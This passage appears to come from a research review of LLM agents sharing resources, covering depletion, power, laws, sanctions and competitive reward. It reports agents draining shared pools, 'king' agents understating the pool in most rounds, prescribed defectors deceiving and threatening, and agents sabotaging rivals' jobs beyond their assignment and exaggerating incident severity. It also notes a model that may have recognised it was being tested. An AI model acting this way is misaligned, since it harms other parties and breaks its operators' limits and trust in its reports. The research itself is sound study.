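where S is the energy in the reserve and r is the renewal rate. The reserve gains nothing when it is empty or full and gains most when it is half full. With r = 0.611, the peak gain is 0.611 × 30 × 0.5, or about 9.17 kWh, and the agents' combined shortage of 11 kWh is 1.2 times that peak. The researchers varied r to set demand at 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times the peak. Heavy use also wore the reserve down slightly, reducing its capacity.

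The instructions told each agent to maintain its "own operational continuity for as long as the run lasts". This meant meeting its fixed demand, limiting how much fallback power it used and how much demand it switched off, and keeping useful charge in its battery. The instructions warned that draining the reserve would reduce its future capacity for everyone, but didn't ask agents to preserve it or cooperate. Each run lasted 24 rounds, though the agents did not know this.

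The table shows the average "reserve gap" over ten runs. This is how far the reserve was below its most productive level at the end of each night, as a fraction of that level. A gap of 0 means the reserve never fell below that level, and 1 would mean it was always empty.

| Demand relative to peak renewal | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
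| 1.1 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 1.2 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

All three models preserved the reserve when renewal could keep up with demand. This is weak evidence of restraint, because the rules barred agents from drawing more than they still needed that night. Agents that stored their surplus and requested their entire shortage every time would also have passed these two tests.

When demand was 1.2 times peak renewal, the average reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7. After that, each further drop reduced the next day's renewal. The reserve became effectively empty in 29 of 30 runs. The agents that drained it were also hurt by the shortage, and at least 93% of their fallback use came in the second half of the run.

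### Why patience could have saved it

To find out whether the agents could have avoided this, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated two benchmarks. In the first, a "social planner" chooses one policy for all four agents to get the best result for the group. In the second, "open access", each agent chooses the best policy for itself, given what the others do. In both, a kWh of fallback power is a loss of 1 and a kWh of switched-off demand is a loss of 0.5.

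The benchmarks also need a discount factor, γ, which sets how much a future loss counts now. With γ = 0.95, a loss counts 5% less for each round of delay, so a loss ten rounds away counts about 60% as much as one in the current round. With γ = 0.90, it counts about 35% as much.

At γ = 0.95, both benchmarks, open access and the social planner, preserved the reserve in all four conditions. The open-access agents maximized only their own rewards, but at this discount factor their own future shortages outweighed the benefit of taking more now. At γ = 0.90, open access produced gaps of 0.356 and 0.582 in the two scarce conditions, while the social planner still preserved the reserve.

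A simplified calculation shows why patience matters so much. With demand at 1.2 times the peak, the agents together need to cut 11 − 9.17 = 1.83 kWh a night to keep the reserve half full. Each agent cuts about 0.46 kWh and loses 0.23 per night. Once the reserve is empty, each goes without the full 2.75 kWh and loses at least 1.38 per night, which is at least 1.15 more.

Suppose three agents make the cut and the fourth never does. Ignoring wear and any initial battery charge, the reserve meets their requests for 21 rounds and then runs out. The fourth agent saves 0.23 a night for 21 nights and then loses an extra 1.15 every night. In present value, these amounts are

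saving = 0.23 × (1 − γ²¹)/(1 − γ)

loss = 1.15 × γ²¹/(1 − γ)

With the agent's selfishness held fixed, which choice is better for it depends on γ. At γ = 0.95, skipping the cut saves the agent 3.0 but loses it 7.8, so it does better by making the cut. At γ = 0.90, skipping the cut saves 2.0 and loses only 1.3, so the agent does better by letting the reserve run out.

The benchmarks assume that each policy requests, contributes and switches off constant fractions throughout, so an agent cannot take too much at first and hold back later. They also assume that the game continues indefinitely. In a run that ended after 24 rounds, the fourth agent would save for 21 nights and suffer for only three, so it would gain overall by refusing to cut, even without discounting. An agent that expected a short run might therefore have had a reason to drain the reserve, although four agents doing so together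 would empty it much sooner and all lose out.

### Impatience or simply meeting demand

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say the agents behave like "impatient optimisers" because their gaps resemble those of open access at a discount factor of about 0.90 to 0.92. They add that this comparison does not measure how the models actually discount the future.

An even simpler rule reproduces Grok's result. Each agent following it stores all its surplus, switches nothing off and requests its entire shortage each night. The initial battery charge makes the first night's requests small. Under the published rules, ignoring wear, the reserve drops below half full in round 5, is nearly empty by round 14 and has an average gap of about 0.58. Requests in the first twelve rounds average 1.11 times peak renewal.

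Grok's agents made early requests of 1.11 times peak renewal and first emptied the reserve in round 14 on average. Their average gap was 0.576. They appear to have met their demand in full until almost nothing was left, which doesn't require weighing the present against the future. GPT's agents made slightly smaller early requests, 1.04 times peak renewal, and their reserve lasted until about round 20.

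Another test counts against a fixed degree of impatience as the explanation. The researchers made the reserve renew faster and raised demand so that it stayed at 1.2 times the peak. Open access at γ = 0.90 then produced a gap of only 0.193, while the models' gaps were between 0.63 and 0.72. A discount factor that roughly fits the main experiment therefore doesn't fit this one.

Poor forecasting is a plausible explanation, because the agents did not see a history of the reserve. To foresee the danger, an agent had to realise that the other three were probably as short of energy as it was, multiply its own shortage by four and compare the result with the expected renewal. More reasoning helped Gemini, whose gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102 with the same goal and information, but made no clear difference to GPT or Grok.

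The instructions may also have contributed. Agents were told to limit how much demand they switched off, but switching off demand was one of the main ways to save the reserve. An agent that served all its demand on a given night was following that part of the instructions, even if it undermined its later supply. The researchers tested only one prompt, so they can't show how much the wording mattered. They also can't rule out a failure to coordinate, since no agent could be sure that the others would make the same sacrifice.

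### When too many agents try at once

Agents cannot deplete a charging station or a test machine, which is free again after each use, but they can overload it.

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, the physicist Neil Johnson (2026) studied seven agents that competed for one to six places. Each round, an agent either tried to get a place or stayed away. If there was room for everyone who tried, those agents gained a point and the others lost one. If too many tried, those who had stayed away gained the point instead.

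Most agents used small language models to predict how many would try in the next round, based on the numbers from recent rounds. Separate code combined this prediction with the capacity, which the agents did not know, to set each agent's chance of trying. Some agents tended to follow the prediction and others to do the opposite.

Johnson compared populations of increasing sophistication. In the simplest, identical agents made independent random choices. The more sophisticated populations combined different models, let agents adjust their behaviour based on their results, and in one case let them group with similar agents.

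The ratio of capacity to the number of agents determined which population did best. When capacity was below about half the number of agents, the simplest population overloaded the system least often. When it was above about 60%, the most sophisticated populations almost never overloaded the system. Johnson found a similar crossover with 11 and 15 agents.

This happens because agents that learn from the same results tend to act together. In the population that formed groups, the seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one loner. With two places, a single group of three is enough to overload the system. With four, one group and the loner fit, and the opposing group tends to stay away.

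Independent agents rarely act together in this way, but they also can't coordinate to avoid an overload. With two places, each agent tries with probability 2/7, and more than two try in about 32% of rounds. With five places, the probability is 5/7, and more than five try in about 36% of rounds.

This comparison gives the simplest agents an advantage. Their chance of trying equals the capacity divided by the number of agents, so their designer must know both figures, while the other agents have neither. When places are scarce, part of the simplest agents' success may come from the designer's good calibration.

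"Increasing intelligence" also has a special meaning here, because Johnson mainly varied diversity, learning and group formation. All the models were tiny by current standards, with 124 to 410 million parameters. He reports that Mori and colleagues found that larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse at the same game, but he gives no figures.

These overloads are better explained by the difficulty of forecasting than by greed, because each agent is trying to predict others whose choices also depend on predictions. When there was only one place, the population that formed groups overloaded the system in 91.5% of rounds, while the agents that followed the predictions won 84.2% of the time. Only agents that stay away can win in an overloaded round, so the agents that followed the predictions must have earned most of their points by staying away.

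### Agents with a strategy for cooperating

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) found agents that used less aggressive strategies than self-interested players would in a single round. In one game, agents running on Gemini Pro bid for shares of a fixed resource. Each received a share in proportion to its bid and had to pay the bid whatever it received.

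Suppose two agents each value the whole resource at 2. If both bid 0.5, each gets half, worth 1, and keeps 0.5 after subtracting its bid. This is the selfish equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing its bid alone. If both cooperate by bidding 0.1, each still gets half but keeps 0.9. However, an agent facing this cooperative bid is tempted to raise its own to about 0.35, which would let it keep about 1.2.

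When Yao and colleagues told agents to maximise their profit in the current round only, the agents settled at the selfish equilibrium. When the researchers instead told them to maximise total profit over ten rounds, the agents lowered their bids together and came close to the best result for the group. But in the same prompt, the researchers also explained that both agents would benefit from lower bids and recommended a strategy of signalling cooperation, matching a low bid and punishing a high one.

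The agents' cooperation is therefore strong evidence that they could follow a cooperative strategy, but weak evidence that they would have chosen one without being advised to. When the researchers gave agents a goal over many rounds without this advice, the agents changed their behaviour only slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started.

Yao and colleagues also tested a two-agent version of Cournot's game, with the same payoffs as the static pool in the theory and V = 15. The agents started at the selfish level of 5 units each and reached 3.75, the best level for the group, by the fifth round. That level corresponds to k = −1 in the pool's formula, meaning each agent acted as if a point for the other were worth as much as a point for itself. Relative reward would push k in the opposite direction.

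This restraint depended on the prospect of future rounds. In one ten-round test, an agent raised its quantity to 4.5 units in round nine and to 5.25 in the last round, when it chose what was best for itself. In groups of more than two, the agents learned to cooperate when they could see each other's choices, but behaved erratically when they could see only the total. From the total they could calculate their own payoffs but not tell who was holding back.

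## How power, rules and messages change depletion

In the experiments with GovSim's lake and the shared energy reserve, every agent had the same rights, and none could stop another from taking too much. Other experiments kept rewards absolute but gave one agent more power, let the group pass laws, or changed what agents heard about one another.

### One agent with the right to take the rest

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* uses a simulation called SovSim, which adapts an experiment on people by Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011). Four agents running the same model share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds and cannot talk to each other. Normally, each may take up to $30 per round. Whatever remains then doubles, up to the $120 limit, but the pool collapses if less than $12 is left. In each round an agent earns

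points = (dollars it takes)/3 + (dollars left in the pool)/4

Under equal rights, all four agents choose at once. In the "boss" version, one agent chooses last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same $30 limit. In the "king" version, one agent also chooses last but may take everything that remains. In a fourth version, the king first tells the others how large the pool is, and may lie. The table shows the average number of rounds the pool lasted over five runs per model.

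| Model | Equal rights | Boss | King | King who announces the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 12 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 12 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| o3 | 12 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12 | 7.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Across these six models, the pool lasted an average of 11.5 rounds under equal rights and 4.5 with a king. Five other models also did worse on average with a king, although Gemini-3.1-Flash, like GPT-4o, preserved the pool in every run.

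A king has little to gain by emptying the pool early. Suppose the other three agents take $15 each from a full pool, leaving $75. Taking all of it earns the king 25 points but ends the game, while taking $15 earns it 20 points and lets the pool refill. If all four agents keep taking $15 each and then take $30 each in the last round, each earns 230 points, or 920 for the group. Llama's groups earned exactly 920 points under equal rights.

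The kings that emptied the pool therefore hurt themselves as well as the others. With a GPT-4o-mini king, the four agents earned 42 points in total, compared with an average of 258 each under equal rights. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time in a separate test, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain this. In such tests, all six models in the table also usually recognised that taking less earns more over several rounds. One GPT-4o-mini king wrote that $78 remained and that it would take $72 to maximise its payoff, which suggests that it considered only the current round.

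Most of the harm came from the right to take everything, not from the word "king" or from lying. When neutral labels replaced "king" and "peasant", GPT-4o-mini still emptied the pool in about one round and GPT-4o still preserved it. Kings misstated the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds, mostly by understating it, but the average survival time fell only from 4.5 rounds to 3.8.

### Laws that the agents write

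A group can also use power to restrain its members. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents govern a version of GovSim's lake. Each agent needs seven units of fish per round and can cover a shortfall from its savings. If its savings run out, it starves and leaves the game for good.

Each round, the agents discuss the situation and may propose laws written as short computer programs. A law can cap catches, impose fines, move savings between agents or expel a member. Software tests each proposal on a copy of the game and shows voters its immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law binds everyone from then on. In the comparison condition, agents can talk but cannot make laws.

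As in GovSim, a full lake can supply half its capacity every round. Rehm varied that capacity to create three regimes. Under abundance, it stays at 100, which supplies 50 units against a combined need of 35. Under duress, it shrinks to 65, and supply over the whole run just equals need, so the group must save early. Under fatal scarcity, it shrinks to 56 and supplies 28 units, enough for four agents but not five. The group then needs resources from outside the lake to keep everyone alive.

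The table gives the percentage of runs that lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving. Each condition had 40 runs, five for each of eight models.

| Regime | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws raised survival by 22.5 percentage points under abundance, but under fatal scarcity they saved only one run in 40. The gain under abundance is uncertain because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The survival measure also counts a run as a success if the group expelled members but nobody starved.

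Under fatal scarcity, agents proposed laws that could have helped but rejected them. Expelling one agent early enough would have reduced the group's needs to what the lake could supply. Agents wrote 118 bills whose previews named the members to be expelled, but 91 of these named two or more, often including the bill's author, and only one of the 91 passed.

Letting a single agent enact laws without a vote raised survival to 15%, not a statistically significant improvement. A treasury of 100 units, enough to feed one agent for fourteen rounds, raised survival to 27.5%. All five agents survived in ten of the eleven successful runs with a treasury, so the agents rarely had to choose a victim. Extended reasoning before decisions also raised survival to 27.5%, but it made agents readier to choose a victim, and all eleven successes relied on expulsion.

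Rehm then held one expulsion law fixed and changed only when it would take effect. Agents approved it 8.3% of the time when the preview showed a named victim leaving at once, and 54.7% of the time when the expulsion would come in a later round and the preview showed no effects. Two thirds of those voting on the deferred version mentioned the expulsion when explaining their vote, so they hadn't simply overlooked it.

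Adding a sentence to the ballot could have an even larger effect. Under fatal scarcity, with the same law and the same lake, agents accepted their own expulsion 34% of the time when no sentence was added, 91% when the sentence reminded them of their duty to the community, and 2.5% when it told them to act in their own interest.

### Discussion, reminders and assigned relations

Piatti and colleagues removed discussion from GovSim to measure its effect, using the four models that had preserved the resource in more than a tenth of their runs. Without discussion, agents overused the resource by 22% more. When agents could talk, they agreed in most conversations on limits at or below the sustainable level. Only about 1% of their remarks excused or punished anyone's behaviour, so discussion seems to have helped mainly by giving them a common limit.

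Agents don't always need to talk to find such a quota. The SovSim agents exchanged no messages, yet most models preserved the pool under equal rights. The agents could easily calculate an equal split of the sustainable amount, and the payoffs also rewarded restraint.

The reminder of what would happen if everyone took too much, which had extended survival in GovSim, also raised each agent's total catch by an average of 29 units out of a possible 120. The reminder combined a moral perspective with a figure for the sustainable harvest, and neither Piatti and colleagues nor Curvo and colleagues tested the two separately.

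In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added a description of the agents' relations to every agent's instructions before the fishing game began. The description covered either attitude (how favourably an agent regarded another), trust (how far it believed the other) or influence (how it responded to the other's proposals). A relation could be positive or negative, and every agent could see all of them.

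The researchers tested four models in groups of three and combined survival, overuse and other results into one score. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and relation, groups with only positive relations clearly outscored groups with only negative ones. The other two results, both from Qwen-3-32B, were uncertain, and in one the positive groups scored lower.

Telling agents that they liked or trusted one another did not reliably improve their scores compared with saying nothing about their relations. In five-agent groups, GPT-4.1 scored about the same with positive relations as with none, Llama-3.3-70B often improved, and GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen sometimes did worse. Much of the contrast between positive and negative relations may therefore arise because hostile relations do harm. Shen and colleagues liken all-negative relations to a competitive framing, so a sense of rivalry may damage a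 shared resource even when no agent earns anything by outdoing the others.

Even a pre-filled number can also shift how much agents take. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) asked seven models to choose once how many tokens (0 to 30) to take from a pool shared by four players. Each token is worth 2.3 − 0.025 × (total taken), so the pool becomes worthless when the total reaches 92. This is the static pool from the theory with V = 92 and different units. The group does best if each player takes 11.5 tokens, but self-interested players would each take 18.4.

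In some versions, the prompt showed a number already filled in, which the model could change. On average, this made the model more likely to choose that number for all six values tested, from 0 to 30. The effect was strongest at 18, close to the self-interested amount. It was weaker when the prompt included the instruction "select whatever number you prefer".

One of the six values was 23, the amount each agent would take under a pure difference reward (92/(4 + 1 − 1) = 23). A careless default can thus push agents towards the same destructive amount as full rivalry. However, Montero-Porras and colleagues tested only single choices, so the agents had no chance to learn from the result.

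### One agent that doesn't cooperate

A group that preserves its resource may still be vulnerable to a single member. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents play for three months, then added a fifth instructed to maximise its own profit without regard for the others. The share of runs that lasted a full year fell from 53% to 33%, and average survival fell from 9.3 months to 6.6. In one run that went well, the newcomer took a large amount at first but cut back after discussions with the group.

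*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested a more calculating opponent in GovSim. One agent in a group of four followed a plan for one of six behaviours: taking too much, deceiving the others, threatening them, punishing them, grabbing resources first, or taking more out of fear of a shortage. A language model drafted several plans for each behaviour, scored them on payoff, persuasiveness and how hard they would be to detect, and kept the best. It then revised that plan as the game went on.

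Averaged over the six behaviours, the uncooperative agent cut survival from 12 rounds to 6.0 in GPT-5-mini groups, from 12 to 5.2 in GPT-4.1-mini groups, and from 10 to 3.5 in Llama-3.1-405B groups. Groups collapsed fastest when this agent was greedy or grabbed first. The punishing agent did the least damage because it acted only when another agent had overused the resource. Without an uncooperative agent, only the two GPT models achieved the perfect stability that the paper's abstract attributes to cooperative agents. Mistral-7B groups lasted one round with or without the uncooperative agent.

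Because the researchers prescribed the bad behaviour, the test measures how fragile the groups were, not how often an agent would harm its group unprompted. It also doesn't show directly whether the uncooperative agent benefited, since the paper reports only the average catch of all agents, which for GPT-5-mini fell from 120 units to 55. If the other three agents caught equal amounts, the reported inequality implies that the uncooperative one caught roughly 99 units and the others about 40 each. By that estimate, it caught far more than the rest of its group but less than it would have by cooperating.

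### Sanctions and contracts in other dilemmas

Groups of people often restrain members like this by penalising them. The main test of sanctions among language-model agents uses a public-goods game, in which agents contribute to a common fund instead of drawing on a common pool. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave each of seven agents 20 tokens per round for 15 rounds. The game multiplied all contributions by 1.6 and split the result equally among the agents. An agent got back about 0.23 tokens for each one it contributed, so contributing helped the group but not the contributor.

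Each round, agents chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the group with sanctions received 20 extra tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent gave another member one token or took three away. The table shows how often agents joined the group with sanctions and how often they contributed five tokens or fewer, which the researchers call free-riding.

| Model | Joined the group with sanctions | Free-riding |
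|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 42.9% | 7.2% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 69.3% |

The last five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Most of them free-rode more than the other models, but o3-mini at medium effort never did. Because the agents chose their own group, the experiment can't show how much sanctions themselves increased contributions. The models that cooperated rarely punished. They gave at least two rewards for every punishment, whereas people in the experiment that inspired this one punished more often than they rewarded.

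Later evidence complicates the title's claim that reasoning corrupts. In Rehm's commons, extra reasoning raised survival under fatal scarcity. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models nearly always refused to cooperate in one-off dilemmas, whether or not they used reasoning. Instructions may matter more than reasoning. GPT-4o never free-rode in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, where agents were given no goal, but it free-rode about 80% of the time in a one-off public-goods game in *CoopEval*, where agents were told to maximise their own points. The two games differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

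*CoopEval* compares several ways of making cooperation worthwhile. It uses four dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, the traveller's dilemma, a trust game and a public-goods game, none of which involves a common-pool resource. Six models played in every combination. In the table, 0% means agents earned what they would if nobody cooperated, and 100% means they earned what they would if everybody did.

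| Mechanism | How it works | Share of the gain from cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents play once | 7% |
| Reputation | Partners change, but agents see their past behaviour | 23–32% |
| Repetition | The same agents keep playing | 59% |
| Mediation | Agents may let a third party with a published plan choose for them | 70% |
| Contracts | Agents agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 80% |

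In theory, all these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among self-interested agents, so the differences reflect how well the models used them. Reputation did worse when agents were also told how their partners' earlier partners had behaved. Agents cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history.

A contract changes the payoffs directly. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator 0. Suppose the players sign a contract that makes a lone defector give the cooperator t points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 3 − t instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns t instead of 0. If t is above 1, cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does.

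### What ranking would change

The king's right to take everything, binding catch limits, sanctions and contracts change how much an agent can earn from a given action. Assigned relations, pre-filled numbers and reminders do not change these payoffs. Discussion may change what an agent expects the others to do, but it changes the payoffs only if the group can enforce what it agrees on.

None of these experiments changed power, rules or messages while also rewarding agents for outscoring each other. Tewolde and colleagues ranked the models only afterwards, and the agents almost never gave competitiveness as a reason for their choices. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* left competitive motives out of its analysis of the agents' reasoning because the agents were pursuing their own payoffs.

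The formula for relative reward shows why the results may not carry over. Each agent's score counts once in its own reward, and the other agents together lose k times that score from theirs. The rewards of the whole group therefore add up to

(1 − k) × (total score)

With k = 0.5, the agents' combined reward rises by only half of any gain from cooperation. With k = 1, their rewards always add up to zero, so no law or contract can leave every agent better off. Agents would then have no shared reason to vote for one, and repeated play would give them no joint benefit to protect.

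Ranking could also mean that agents gain from the harmful acts in these experiments. A SovSim king that takes the remaining $75 in the first round loses 205 points compared with equal sharing throughout, but each of the others loses 225. By the condition for harming every rival, the king gains if k is above 205/225, or about 0.91. It might gain more by seizing the pool later. On the rough estimate above, the uncooperative GPT-5-mini agent lost 21 units and each of the others lost 80, so it would gain from its behaviour if k were above about 0.26.

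An agent could likewise profit from punishing a rival that has done nothing wrong. Punishment in the public-goods game costs the punisher one token and the target three, which benefits the punisher if 3k/(N − 1) is greater than 1. With seven agents, this is impossible for any k up to 1, but with two, it is true whenever k is above a third.

Contracts would need larger payments. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperation remains the better choice only if

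t > (1 + 2k)/(1 + k)

The required payment rises from 1 point under absolute reward to 1.5 under a pure difference reward. An operator could impose that payment even if the agents would not agree to it. The operator could also lower k, or narrow the prize spread if the agents compete for a prize.

A reminder about overfishing offers less protection than an enforced payment because its effect depends on what the agent wants. An agent that wants to catch more fish over a year can use the reminder to earn more. But an agent with k = 1 gains nothing from a fuller lake if its rivals benefit as much as it does, and it can learn from the same reminder how much to take to ruin them.

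## Experiments that switch relative reward on and off

To test whether relative reward causes harm, an experimenter has to change only the reward rule. The commons experiments kept rewards absolute, but Kanchi changed the rule in the simulated release system that inspired the example of agents A and B. Kanchi also varied what the agents knew about the harmful act.

### The reward formula

In each run, or episode, two agents running the same model each prepare one release, a series of jobs that must pass by round 12. As in that example, they share a queue for test machines, and each can cancel or restart the other's work. Doing so is a scope crossing, an action on a resource assigned to another agent. The system allows this even though it violates the assignment. In this simulation, a scope crossing is the only way to set the other agent back, and it can reduce that agent's score from 100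 to 0.

Each agent receives

R = (1 − λ)·own + λ·(50 + (own − peer)/2)

Here "own" and "peer" are the two agents' scores, and λ sets how competitive the reward is. Collecting the terms gives

R = (1 − λ/2)·own − (λ/2)·peer + 50λ

The last term is the same whatever the agents do. The weight on the rival's score is therefore

k = (λ/2)/(1 − λ/2) = λ/(2 − λ)

The reward is absolute at λ = 0 and a pure difference at λ = 1. Between these values, k is smaller than λ. At λ = 0.5, for example, a point for the rival lowers the agent's reward only a third as much as a point of its own raises it.

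Wrecking the rival's release, which takes the rival from 100 to 0, raises R by 50λ. Under a purely competitive reward (λ = 1), that is 50 points, the same amount an agent gains by finishing its own release and moving from 0 to 100.

The simulation puts one agent behind. If that agent is going to score zero anyway, a crossing doesn't lower its score, so harming its rivals increases its reward at any λ above zero.

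### What made agents cross

Kanchi varied three conditions independently. The reward was either competitive or independent of the other agent's score. The prompt either listed the harmful action among the agent's options or left it out, though the agent always had the necessary tool. The prompt also either stated the action's payoff or omitted it. Three models played 52 episodes in each of the eight combinations. The table shows how many of those 52 episodes included a crossing.

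| Reward | Harmful action | Payoff | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Unlisted | Stated or unstated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Competitive | Unlisted | Stated or unstated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed | Unstated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Competitive | Listed | Unstated | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Independent | Listed | Stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Listed | Stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

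The reward rule made the most difference when the prompt both listed the action and stated its payoff. In that case, agents crossed in 9 of 156 episodes with independent reward and in 118 of 156 with competitive reward. Kanchi's nine main statistical comparisons do not include this one, but the differences are too large to attribute to chance. Even the smallest, GLM-5's increase from 0 to 18, would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 experiments.

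Without a stated payoff, competition had a clear effect only on Sonnet 4.5. The increases for GLM-5 and DeepSeek were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although GLM-5's came close. Stating the payoff under competitive reward significantly increased crossings in all three models. An agent could have worked out the payoff from the reward formula, but DeepSeek's jump from 3 to 48 suggests that it seldom did so unprompted.

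Kanchi concludes that how the action is presented, rather than the incentive, is decisive. The counts support giving the two factors more equal weight, since leaving the action off the list eliminated crossings and making the reward independent nearly eliminated them.

The agents shared test machines in every condition, so even an agent with independent reward might have cancelled a rival's job to get a machine sooner. But agents crossed in only 9 of the 312 episodes that combined independent reward with a listed action. Sharing machines therefore can't explain most of the crossings under competition, where each agent's reward also depended on its rivals' scores.

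The timing and content of the agents' written reasoning match the effect of changing the reward. In 347 of 396 crossings in the release system (88%), the agent mentioned the reward formula or its relative standing, and in 196 it wrote out the competitive arithmetic. This reasoning may, however, be a justification for a choice the model would have made anyway.

The zeros for unlisted actions are only partly reassuring. GLM-5 returned no text in roughly a third of its calls in two of those conditions, so some of its apparent restraint was a failure to respond. Kanchi also doesn't claim that agents can never find such an action on their own. The software around an agent may list every resource by default. An operator who then adds a competitive reward has created much of the risky combination without intending harm.

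### When the agent could still succeed

Agents that started behind never completed their own release in 1,247 episodes. They could have in principle, since simulated optimal play finished by round 9 or 10. But an agent with no realistic chance of finishing has little to lose by harming its rival. The experiment therefore can't show whether an agent would give up a good chance of success to harm its rival, or how much of its own score it would sacrifice.

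Kanchi's other simulation partly addresses this. Two agents act as security analysts, each with one incident to resolve by a deadline, and compete for an "escalation slot" that goes to the more severe incident. Kanchi reworked the schedule so that both could finish with two rounds to spare. Even so, Sonnet 4.5 crossed in 27 of 40 episodes, DeepSeek in 24 and GLM-5 in 3. The other agent missed a deadline it could have met in 15 episodes with Sonnet and 14 with DeepSeek.

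These agents harmed rivals even though both could have succeeded. But the comparison did not switch relative reward off, so it can't show how many crossings the reward caused. In an earlier version of the incident queue, 43 of 44 crossings came from an agent that was shut out of the shared slot at the time, so competition for the slot may have mattered more there than in the release system. An authorisation check that refused actions on another agent's resources stopped the crossings, but agents could still delay a rival by exaggerating the severity of their own incident.

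According to the paper's text, no model in the earlier version crossed when the prompt left the action out, but the table shows GLM-5 crossing once in ten episodes. This doesn't change the main result from the release system, but it suggests that listing the action in the prompt may not be strictly necessary for a model to cross.

The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and both settings are simulated. A fixed program, not another language model, identified the crossings, and Kanchi published the logs so that others can repeat the analysis. Fifty episodes with Sonnet 4.5 crashed, and the software deleted their partial logs before trying again. Kanchi reran 44 of them cleanly and expects any resulting error to be a slight undercount of crossings.

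The main experiment also compares only independent and competitive reward, so it can't show whether crossings would decline steadily as λ fell or persist until λ reached zero. In theory, an agent that loses nothing by causing harm benefits from it at every λ above zero, but a model that causes harm for a benefit of 50 points might not do so for a small one.

### Models that left the rival alone

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did not cross in any of their 100 episodes. Each model ran 30 episodes in the early incident queue and 20 in the release system. Neither took part in the main experiment with eight combinations.

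At least 20 of the 100 episodes left the harmful action off the list, and even the other models almost never crossed in that condition. The incident queue with the action listed and its effect stated is a more revealing comparison. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 crossed in none of their ten episodes each there, while Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each crossed in nine of ten. Ten episodes are still few, since a model that crosses about a quarter of the time would occasionally go ten episodes without crossing.

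The newer models could gain by crossing, and in some of their written reasoning they noticed the opportunity and rejected it. Sonnet 5.5 described sabotage as a "tempting shortcut" that would harm the other participant. About 88% of refusals cited harm or fairness, and about 28% cited ownership or the limits of the assignment. These percentages are approximate because they come from a keyword search with only some checking by hand. If they are roughly right, the models refused more to avoid harm than to respect their assignments, and they might still interfere with another agent's resource when they thought it harmless.

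Opus 5.5 may have recognised that it was in a test. If so, its restraint might not extend to ordinary work, so Kanchi treats Sonnet 5.5 as the clearer example. The two models also ran with a different randomness setting from the others, because they did not support the one used elsewhere. Kanchi does not claim a general trend towards restraint.

GPT-6 Astra also never crossed in the incident queue. But GPT-6 and Qwen3-Coder returned no text in 92% to 96% of their calls, so there is no reasoning to show whether GPT-6 refused, overlooked the action or failed to engage with the task. Qwen3-Coder crossed in three of ten episodes when the prompt stated the effect, so a model could act without explaining itself.

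### Giving up points to stay ahead

An agent may also value a lead that earns it no extra reward. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) looked for this with choices that resemble psychological tests of envy. Eight language models each chose among four options that gave points to both the model and a peer. The researchers then told the model that it was ahead or behind, by a little or a lot, and let it change its choice. Finally, they told it what the peer had supposedly chosen and let it change again. The researchers supplied the peer's choices, and no second model played.

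The options are a useful test of k. The table shows one of the experiment's three sets and adds the values of k for which each option gives the highest relative reward, own − k × peer.

| Option | Points for the model | Points for the peer | Best choice when k is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | below 1/6 |
| B | 4 | 1 | between 1/6 and 2/3 |
| C | 2 | −2 | between 2/3 and 3/4 |
| D | −1 | −6 | above 3/4 |

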